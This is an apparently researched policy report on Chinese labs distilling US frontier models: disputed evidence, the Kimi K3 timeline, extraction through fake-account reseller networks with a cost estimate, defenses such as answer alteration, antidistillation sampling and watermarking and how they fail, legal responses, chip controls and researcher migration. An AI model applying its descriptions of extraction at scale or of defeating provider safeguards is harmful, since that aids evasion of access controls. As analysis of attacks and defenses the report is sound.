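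In February 2026, Lambert thought that distilled data could help a lab catch up much more quickly in particular skills, especially if the lab had no full training pipeline of its own. But he would not call the data a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. By August he thought the effect was shrinking. Good example answers made a large difference when supervised fine-tuning provided most of the improvement over the base model, but reinforcement learning now provides much more of that improvement.

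Lambert still expects distillation to help when a model enters a new field, such as the physics problems in CritPt, a benchmark on which the US labs are far ahead. A lab could collect some problems, get a frontier model to solve them and use the solutions for a first round of fine-tuning. It would then have to generate and filter more data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning to get anywhere near the best Chinese models. Lambert builds open models with synthetic data, so he has an interest in distillation remaining acceptable, but he has also run this kind of training.

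Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, thinks distillation matters more to some labs than others. In his newsletter Interconnected, he describes it as a way to make up for a shortage of training data. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor millions of dollars for tasks that software engineers and other professionals have solved and graded. Xu says China has no comparable industry, and one research team told him that the Chinese vendors it had tried were a waste of time. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax get data from American models instead. Labs inside large technology companies can use their parent company's data, such as ByteDance's video.

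Xu noted that Anthropic had named only independent labs, but by June 28 Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of using fake accounts to extract capabilities from Claude, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Xu had allowed for this possibility, and the accusation doesn't contradict his main point that big companies depend less on distillation. Still, if a company with its own data went to the trouble of using fake accounts, it must have expected to gain something.

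If American labs cut off access completely, Xu expects a temporary setback for the labs that rely on distillation, since a Chinese data industry could grow to meet the demand. He suggests that allowing some distillation might keep a competitor behind, on the theory that a student model can't surpass its teacher. Lambert disputes that theory, recalling that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models once outperformed its larger Opus models. He credits much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

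Chinese labs can now also use Chinese models as teachers instead of American ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose supervised fine-tuning data came mainly from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which wrote both the tasks and the example solutions. If K3 was trained partly on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's capabilities may reach K2-Horizon without its developers querying Claude.

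The evidence supports Lambert's position better than the agencies'. Distillation saves computing power and human labor at the start of post-training, and it helps most with skills a lab has not yet developed. But a large collection of answers would not have given these labs a strong base model or the ability to run reinforcement learning at scale, which both account for much of a modern model's performance.

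### Did Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. In August, Lambert wrote that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, because of the timing. The release dates are public:

- **June 9, 2026:** Anthropic launches Fable 5.
- **June 12:** Anthropic disables it for all customers after a US export control directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.
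- **July 1:** Anthropic restores access, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports.
- **July 16:** Moonshot unveils K3, which Fortune (2026) describes as the largest open-weight language model available at the time.
- **July 27:** Moonshot publishes K3's weights and a technical report, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Moonshot could have queried Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3 came out. Randy Xia, the Moonshot employee who joked about a Guinness record, counted 15 days from July 1, but he left out the three days in June. The release of the weights on July 27 extends this window little, if at all, because customers could already use K3 on July 16.

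Eighteen days is enough to collect a supervised fine-tuning set, which Lambert says contains on the order of a million prompts. That would take about 56,000 prompts a day, or fewer than three per account on a 20,000-account reseller network like the one Anthropic found. At 10,000 output tokens per answer, the bill would be around $500,000. The main difficulty would be Anthropic's new safeguard, which sends requests that look like distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Some of the answers Moonshot collected by querying Fable may therefore have come from Opus.

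Using the data in time would have been much harder. Fine-tuning normally comes before most of the reinforcement learning, and Moonshot could hardly have repeated the reinforcement learning for a model of more than two and a half trillion parameters in the days that remained. A late round of training on Fable's answers would have been faster. This is technically possible, since *K2-Horizon* reports supervised fine-tuning on three models after reinforcement learning. It could have improved K3's style or a few particular skills, but it could not have produced most of what the model can do.

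K3 more plausibly learned from earlier Claude models. The agencies list several that Moonshot distilled, going back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic reported 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges in February, months before Fable existed. ignacyr's personal blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (2026) says that K3 identifies itself as Claude 15 percent of the time. If accurate, this suggests that K3 trained on Claude's text, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote that text, some of which could have come from web pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, judged K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* (2026).

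The agencies and Lambert could both be right. The agencies say that Moonshot took a lot of data from Fable for K3, while Lambert says the data probably did not affect the result. Moonshot may also have wanted the data for later versions. Anthropic can check at least part of this, since it keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days and would still have had the July requests when the White House made its accusation. US officials have not published any of those records.

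### How to measure the effect

The size of a dataset is not a measure of how much a model gained from it. Researchers could measure the gain directly by training the same base model several times and changing only the source of the first example answers. One version would start from Claude's or GPT's answers, another from those of an open Chinese model, and a third from the base model's own best attempts, selected by an automatic check. Each version would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the researchers would record how much computing power it needed to reach a given score on tests that none of the versions had trained on.

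They could then convert the difference into time. RAND researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without American data needed twice as much reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning made up half the computing power used in the original training. The total would rise by half, which at that rate equals a little under five months of progress. If the total rose by a tenth instead, the difference would be about one month.

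A group such as the Allen Institute, which publishes its data and training methods, could run this experiment with the American providers' permission. It would have to test models of several sizes, because DeepSeek's results suggest that distillation matters much more for small ones. It should also test familiar and new skills separately, since Lambert expects most of the benefit to be in the new ones.

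Even then, the result would apply only to the experimenters' recipe. Estimating the effect on Kimi or MiniMax would also require knowing how much text from American models went into their training, which only the Chinese labs know. Outsiders could get a rough idea if American providers managed to cut off distillation on a known date. If Xu is right, the independent labs would then fall behind for a while, and the labs inside large companies would hardly slow down. If the US agencies are right, all six of the accused companies would fall behind and would not catch up quickly.

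## Can distillation be stopped?

American providers have not stopped distillation, but by late 2026 they had apparently made it harder. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly to blame (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

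The sources are anonymous, and a developer that is running late may prefer to blame its rivals' safeguards. Even if the sources are right, tighter controls at two companies shifted some of the copying to two others. The traffic also continued after Anthropic's February disclosures. By September, Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, up from 3.4 million, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

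Nearly every defense also affects honest customers. As Jiang (2026) notes in *DistillGuard*, a provider can't tell a request meant for distillation from a legitimate one.

### Watching accounts and checking customers

Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests and limit each account's usage. But legitimate customers also produce repetitive traffic, for example when they grade thousands of essays or test their own chatbots. Anthropic reduces the harm of false alarms by sending suspicious Fable 5 requests to an older model, so a wrongly suspected customer gets a weaker answer but keeps the account.

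Providers can also ask new customers to prove who they are. These checks slow sign-up and require people to hand over more personal data. They are hardest on students, small firms and customers in countries where documents are difficult to verify, and barely affect large companies that already have contracts.

### Hiding the reasoning

The interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace, so a customer who gets a wrong answer can't follow the reasoning to the step where it went wrong. Providers could also shorten the answers, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) points out that a researcher who asks for a proof needs every step as much as someone trying to copy the model does.

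Developers have also lost some useful features. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers now restrict access to the probabilities of the most likely tokens because of the risk of extraction. Developers had used these to estimate how sure a model was. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from changing a conversation's history (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Developers can therefore no longer edit old messages to shorten or correct a long exchange.

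### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the text it sends so that a model trained on it learns less. It might paraphrase answers, insert wrong ones, or steer its own model toward words chosen to impair the one being trained. Leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code contained one such measure, which silently adds invented tools to the instructions in some sessions.

Jiang tested nine versions of these defenses on a pair of open models from Alibaba. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was the teacher, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the student. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang then altered the answers in one of four ways before training the student on them:

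- paraphrasing them, at three strengths
- replacing 5, 15 or 30 percent of them with plausible wrong answers
- removing the working and leaving only the result
- cutting them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens

Each student then took three tests, covering competition mathematics, Python programming and general conversation. Only one of the 27 combinations of defense and test made a large difference. Removing the working lowered the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but did not hurt its programming. In the other 26 cases, the student kept at least 93 percent of the score it got with unaltered answers. Even when 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the main drop was in conversation, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

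In some respects, these results probably understate what the defenses can do. The student was a capable model that could already write code, so a defense had little to take away. The two models also came from the same family. On the other hand, Jiang assumed an unsophisticated copier, and a capable lab would do at least as well.

Antidistillation sampling has had larger effects but does more harm to the teacher's own answers. It changes the odds of each word the teacher generates so that the text is bad training material. Libon and colleagues found that it cut a student's accuracy by about 40 percent when the provider accepted a 20 percent loss in the teacher's accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. A provider could alter answers only for accounts it suspects, but a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse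 answers, possibly without knowing it.

The two groups also question how researchers measure success. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, found that whether they judged a defense effective depended on the abilities they assumed the copier had. Javaheri and colleagues, at Oxford, found that protection measured right after distillation can disappear with further training of the student model. Chinese labs do such training, so a defense's success in a short test is weak evidence that it would work against Kimi or GLM.

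### Marking answers to identify copies

Watermarking a model's text doesn't prevent copying, but it could provide the evidence that has been missing from the public accusations. As the model generates each word, a secret key and the last few words determine a random "green list" containing a fixed share of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favors words on that list. Readers wouldn't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker version of the same preference.

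To test a suspect model, the provider gives it *n* pieces of text and measures *g*, the average probability that its next word is green. A model that never saw marked text should score close to γ, the green share of the vocabulary. The chance that such a model scores *g* or higher by luck is at most:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the suspect chooses green words 55 percent of the time. A sample of 100 pieces of text is too little evidence, since the formula gives 0.61. With 1,000 pieces it gives 0.007, less than one chance in a hundred. The provider can run this test directly on any open-weight model, and most of the accused companies publish their weights.

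The cost is quality, because a simple mark raises every green word equally, including words that make no sense. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce this cost by using a stand-in for the unknown student. They raise each word's score in proportion to:

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

*q* is the stand-in's probability for a word, *S* is the green list, and the bracketed 1 equals 1 for a green word and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the sentence about pouring milk, the stand-in gives "cup" 0.70, "bowl" 0.28 and "car" 0.02. If "cup" and "car" are green, the simple mark raises both by the same amount. The new mark raises "cup" 35 times as much as "car" and lowers "bowl". On a set of grade-school math problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the formula's result fell from 0.09 to 0.01.

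Even 0.01 is too weak to support an accusation if a provider tests many models, since one in a hundred models that never trained on its outputs could test positive. Xu and colleagues also tested students right after fine-tuning, without the long reinforcement learning that a commercial model goes through. And marked text that customers post online can end up in anyone's pretraining data. Still, a provider that used a different key for each model could learn which of its models a rival had trained on. This might have settled the dispute over whether Fable 5's answers were used to train Kimi K3.

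### Sharing data, or not selling

Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta is a good reason for the providers to work together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they have shared little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors share, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article, whose author's organization has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance, argues that sharing narrow technical indicators would probably be legal. Cautious company lawyers will still limit sharing until the agencies confirm this. The agencies issued a similar statement for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress put the protection into law the next year.

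Sharing has drawbacks for customers too. Rival companies would exchange data about them, and a customer whom one provider flags by mistake could lose access to several at once.

A developer can also keep a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that competitors can't query it and therefore can't distill it. But honest customers can't use it either, and the developer gives up the sales that would pay for the next model, so companies are likely to withhold only models they consider dangerous.

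### What the law covers

No US law makes distillation itself a crime. Companies can sue over stolen secrets under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, doubts that this law or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is strong enough to deal with state-affiliated copying on an industrial scale.

Trade secret law is a poor fit for distillation because providers sell their models' answers to the public, and federal law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A provider could reply that answers obtained through false accounts were not obtained lawfully, and that it never sold the reasoning it hides. Constantin mentions OpenAI's claim that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which would therefore make a stronger case than a claim about ordinary answers.

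Copyright is an even weaker defense. US copyright requires a human author, so text that a model wrote alone probably has no protection. US labs that call their own training on books fair use would also have trouble arguing that training on Claude's answers is different.

The remaining option is to sue for breach of contract, which a Chinese developer has little reason to fear. A court would probably agree that the copier had broken the terms of service, but the provider first has to find out who is behind a false name. Then it has to sue a company that may have no assets in the United States, and show how much money the copying cost.

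### Washington's response

In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, known as NSTM-4 and signed by Michael Kratsios, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. It promised to tell companies what it knew about the campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It also recognized that distillation has legitimate uses. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

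The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) by 43 votes to 0 the day before the memorandum. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, or from many accounts acting together. Training that follows the owner's terms is exempt.

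The bill relies on export controls and sanctions, not on criminal trials for distillation. Within 180 days, the government would have to identify the companies responsible and the networks that sell them accounts. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their assets. The required assessment would be valuable, according to an article in Just Security, because the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

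The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and require about five full-time employees. It expected the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". In June Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment, apparently to the annual defense bill, according to a draft from the House Rules Committee (2026). As of early December, there was no report that Congress had enacted it.

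A newer, milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The administration has been slower to punish companies than to accuse them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The September advisory named six companies without penalizing them. As of mid-October, Zhou reports, Washington had not put anyone on the Entity List over distillation. Measures reported since then concern chips and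 overseas data centers.

The Commerce Department had already added Z.AI to the list in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernize China's military. The company has kept releasing strong models, which suggests that a listing alone would not stop the other five. Chinese companies already need licenses for advanced American chips, so a listing mostly adds restrictions on less advanced technology.

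### Going further, and the risk to open research

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, argues that the memorandum and the bill leave important gaps. It recommends that the White House name the legal powers it would use, and that the bill address the antitrust problem, let agencies share what they learn, and bar agencies from using models made by the companies responsible for distillation. Its most consequential proposal is for Congress to define distillation by those companies as connected to trade secret theft, a question the courts have not settled. The State Department could then use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the law it applied to Linwei Ding's start-up in October.

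A Just Security article recommends escalating in steps, starting with the Entity List and moving to asset freezes if the copying continues. It argues that the president should keep discretion, because a threat that officials can withdraw gives Chinese labs a reason to stop. A freeze would also hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers more carefully, and firms that had built products on Kimi or Qwen would have to determine whether they could keep using them.

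Nathan Lambert warned in *The Distillation Panic* (May 2026) that broad rules would hurt open research in the United States. The House bill as introduced supports his concern, because its definition of an "entity of concern" covers any foreign organization that carries out a model extraction attack, wherever it is based. A European university that trained a small model on GPT's answers, against OpenAI's terms, could meet that definition. Americans might then have to stop working with the university or building on its model. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants the bill changed to spare legitimate research. Limiting the bill to companies in the named countries and to campaigns that use false accounts would remove most of this risk and still cover nearly everything in the September advisory.

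None of these measures would easily contain capabilities that have already spread through open-weight Chinese models, because sanctions on the original lab would not remove the copies others have downloaded.

### Would limits on chips do more?

IAPS also urged the Commerce Department to consider that distillers could rent American chips outside China. The November rule now restricts such rentals. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), the license requirement applies when a foreign data center supplies companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips or 330 newer B200s.

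That is little by frontier standards. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 750 chips would take about five months to repeat the run, and Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as V3.

The insiders' accounts suggest that the chip rule could cause longer delays than the safeguards have. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5 but still hoped to release it by the end of the year, so the safeguards caused at most part of a one- to two-month delay. The chip restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot is more exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad, which were reportedly crucial to K3. It expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely.

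However, the rule doesn't cut off access entirely. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Z.AI has partly opened a data center that runs on Chinese chips. IAPS notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model inside China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the controls were supposed to keep out. Better methods also make up for some missing chips. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size, and said that a new design let it match much larger models.

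Chip controls and limits on distillation work better together than either does alone. Tighter chip controls make distillation more attractive, and a lab that also loses access to US models' outputs has to use more of its scarce computing power to replace them. Chip controls have a much broader effect because every stage of training needs chips, so they also slow Chinese developers who have copied nothing.

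## Where do Chinese-born AI researchers work, and what do they carry with them?

A researcher who has worked at an American lab can take a job in China and bring years of experience, usually legally. Limits on chips and distillation don't prevent this. How much it helps Chinese developers depends first on how many researchers move, and most of the leading Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States have stayed.

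### Most of those who came have stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, follows up 100 leading AI researchers from 2019. All 100 had taken their first degree in China and were doing research at US institutions. They came from a sample of 675 authors with papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Most such studies use the first degree as a rough stand-in for country of origin, so they miss people who were born in China but went to college abroad.

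Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the US for a doctorate have stayed long term, so this group stayed at nearly the usual rate despite years of rising tension.

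The sample is only a hundred people, so the true return rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent. These researchers were also in the US before ChatGPT raised demand for their skills in both countries, so people who finished a doctorate in 2024 may choose differently. A University of Texas doctoral student quoted by KrASIA guessed that 30 percent of the AI researchers around them go back to China, three times the rate in the Carnegie sample.

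### Far more never leave China

The newest count, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), covers many more people. It traces more than 10,000 of the 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors from first degree to current employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details.

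| NeurIPS authors in the sample | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 column comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who give slightly different figures for 2022 (42 percent in the US and 28 percent in China). The samples for the earlier years were also much smaller. Neither difference is large enough to explain the trend.

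The last row is compatible with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed in the US, because the two studies followed different people. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked researchers who had already moved to America. Ma and Yang counted everyone with a Chinese first degree, so their 69 percent includes both people who came back and people who never left.

People who never left probably make up most of China's growing share of AI talent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a separate count by The Economist, in which nearly 70 percent of researchers with a Chinese first degree were still in China in 2025 and around three-fifths had continued their studies there. If nearly all of those who studied at home also stayed to work, only about one in ten had studied abroad and returned. Researchers who have never worked abroad have no know-how from American labs to bring home, so most of that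 share is not a leak from the United States.

Ma and Yang also report that the US had 30 researchers of Chinese origin for every researcher of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022, and that the US had a net gain of 2,145 researchers. These figures compare where people studied with where they now work. They exclude moves made in 2025 and don't show how many people left an American lab for a Chinese one.

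Conference authors are also an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier models, because companies that keep their best methods secret presumably publish fewer papers. Google ranked first among the authors' employers in 2022 and Peking University ranks first now, but some of Google's fall may reflect secrecy rather than a loss of staff.

Ma and Yang attribute the rising share of researchers who stay in China to better jobs in its AI industry and to tighter US visa rules, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Stan reports that the US government has since proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

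Researchers often return for personal reasons. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article, mentions a researcher who had studied at MIT and lived apart from his wife. He went home to be with her and joined Z.AI.

### How much US labs gain

The same migration has supplied American labs with much of their staff. Sheehan and Zhuang report that among top researchers at US institutions in 2019, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China and 42 percent elsewhere. The combined 69 percent with foreign first degrees fits a July 2023 estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad.

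Both figures are old, but the Chinese share has since grown. Among NeurIPS authors who work in the US, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to Ma and Yang. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) put non-citizens at nearly half of new PhDs from US universities in fields relevant to AI.

When Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, as 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) reports. The GPT-5 figure is probably a better guide to a typical lab, because Zuckerberg's 11 were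 star researchers, but it leaves out people who were born in China and earned all their degrees in America.

Ideas also moved from China to the United States. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing developed the residual network, a design that makes very deep neural networks trainable. Nearly all of today's generative models use it. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

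### Who built DeepSeek

Researchers have studied DeepSeek's staff more thoroughly than any other Chinese lab's. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, to look up the 223 people listed as authors on the company's first five papers, including the one on R1. They found past or present employers and universities for 201 of them.

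More than half (111) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the US, and only three of them were still there by 2025.

Very few of the 49 appear to have worked at a company that trains frontier models. Universities and hospitals make up most of the American institutions on Zegart and Johnston's list, which doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google appears once, as a current employer, so if that entry is correct, a DeepSeek author moved to Google rather than from it.

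The catalog has errors, though. The list also includes a children's hospital, the drug company Pfizer, a fuel-cell maker and a charity for infants and toddlers. These are unlikely affiliations for a DeepSeek engineer, and some probably belong to other people with the same name. Such mix-ups would make the American share look too high. But because the catalog relies on publications, it would also miss an engineer who worked at OpenAI without publishing a paper there.

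In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, the Stanford policy institute where Zegart works, published an update that adds DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had been only at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. The share with any American affiliation rose from 24 to 30 percent.

Johnston and Zegart rightly describe the returnees, who include the company's most cited researchers, as carrying methods from the US research system to China. But most American university research is public, so a year at Stanford gives someone skills and contacts, and very little that a frontier lab wants to keep secret.

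No comparable count seems to exist for Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent. DeepSeek may not be typical, since large companies can pay more for people with experience abroad.

### Moves from US labs to Chinese companies

The clearest recent case is Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher who moved to Tencent in 2025 and took a senior role in its AI work. Early the same year, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired the Google research executive Wu Yonghui to lead research at Seed, the unit that builds its models. Both men came from companies with unpublished methods that a Chinese competitor would want to know.

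Nobody has publicly tied an improvement in a Tencent or ByteDance model to what either man learned in America, and it would be hard to do. In about a year, Tencent also hired some 30 engineers from ByteDance's Seed unit, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). One of them now runs Tencent's team for models that handle images and sound as well as text. If Tencent's models improve, outsiders can't tell how much is due to the man from OpenAI, the 30 engineers from ByteDance, or more chips. Such hiring can also spread know-how from an American lab quickly from one Chinese company to the next.

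The most famous returnee is Yang Zhilin, who in 2023 founded Moonshot, one of the United States' strongest AI rivals. He trained in the United States, but his career is not evidence that a frontier lab's secrets reached China. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers, and interned at Google and Meta. Apple wanted to hire him, but he returned to China after finishing his doctorate in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). What he learned inside American companies therefore predates ChatGPT by about three years, and his best-known work from that time is public.

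Lists of such moves are also easy to get wrong. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, but he went to Google. According to Metz and Tan, he wrote that he had left partly because he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's "anti-China statements".

### What a researcher can remember

Much of a lab's know-how is tacit, meaning people have not written it down and sometimes could not fully explain it. Published papers usually leave out failed methods, but people who were there remember which ideas looked good on small models and stopped helping on large ones.

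Suppose that one of ten plausible ideas will fix a problem, and testing each one costs $1 million in computing time. A team that tries them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average. A new colleague who knows that six of the ideas don't work can cut that average to 2.5, saving the team about $3 million without telling it which idea does work.

Researchers also remember rough settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much training changes a model's weights at each step. If it is too high, a training run can collapse, and if it is too low, the run wastes weeks of computing time. The best value depends on the model and the data, so an exact number from OpenAI may be useless at Tencent, but knowing the likely range spares the team many trial runs. Experienced researchers also have a sense of which odd results are worth retesting.

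Researchers can lawfully take most of this knowledge to a new job, and California, where most US frontier labs are based, does not let employers bar people from joining a competitor. A specific secret stays legally protected even if a researcher has it only in memory. The learning rate used to train an unreleased model might count as a secret, but a good sense of which learning rates work is experience they can take with them.

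Tacit knowledge also leaves very little evidence. Google could reconstruct Linwei Ding's uploads from its own records, but no system records a remark like "I wouldn't bother with that". If a lab skips a dead end because of such a remark, outsiders can't distinguish that from good judgment.

### How much does it help?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, doubts that spillovers of this kind can make up for the American advantage in computing power. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need months to train a model with it. But MiniMax and Z.AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and they could skip many of those experiments if they already knew what worked.

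Epoch AI also argues that the exchange runs both ways. Staff also move from small labs to large ones, and American labs read Chinese papers and study Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, which has long had research labs in China, has shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 prominent papers since 2018, according to an analysis by the research platform alphaXiv that Metz and Tan cite.

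One researcher who moves from OpenAI to Tencent could carry more unpublished knowledge than several who move the other way. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so an American lab can learn them without hiring anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about theirs, and a Chinese lab may have no lawful way to learn the details except from someone who has worked there.

So far, few people seem to have made that move. Pay is one likely reason. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI estimates that they earn about twice as much even after adjusting for the cost of living. Chinese companies have become more competitive for elite specialists, however, with ChinaTechNews reporting packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year.

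The United States still gains far more Chinese-born AI researchers than it loses. Seventeen of every 20 researchers in the 2019 group were still working there, many of them at the companies whose secrets are at issue. But fewer new researchers have been arriving, and although those who stay in China take no secrets from American labs, the labs also lose the work they would have done.

### China's limits on travel

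Beijing also worries about losing AI talent and knowledge to other countries. According to Bloomberg's sources, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad since early 2026. Such rules had long applied to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

New State Council exit and entry rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. The measure is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers every family in the same position.

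InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which retells the Bloomberg report, links the policy to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. Officials feared losing technology and talent, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal.

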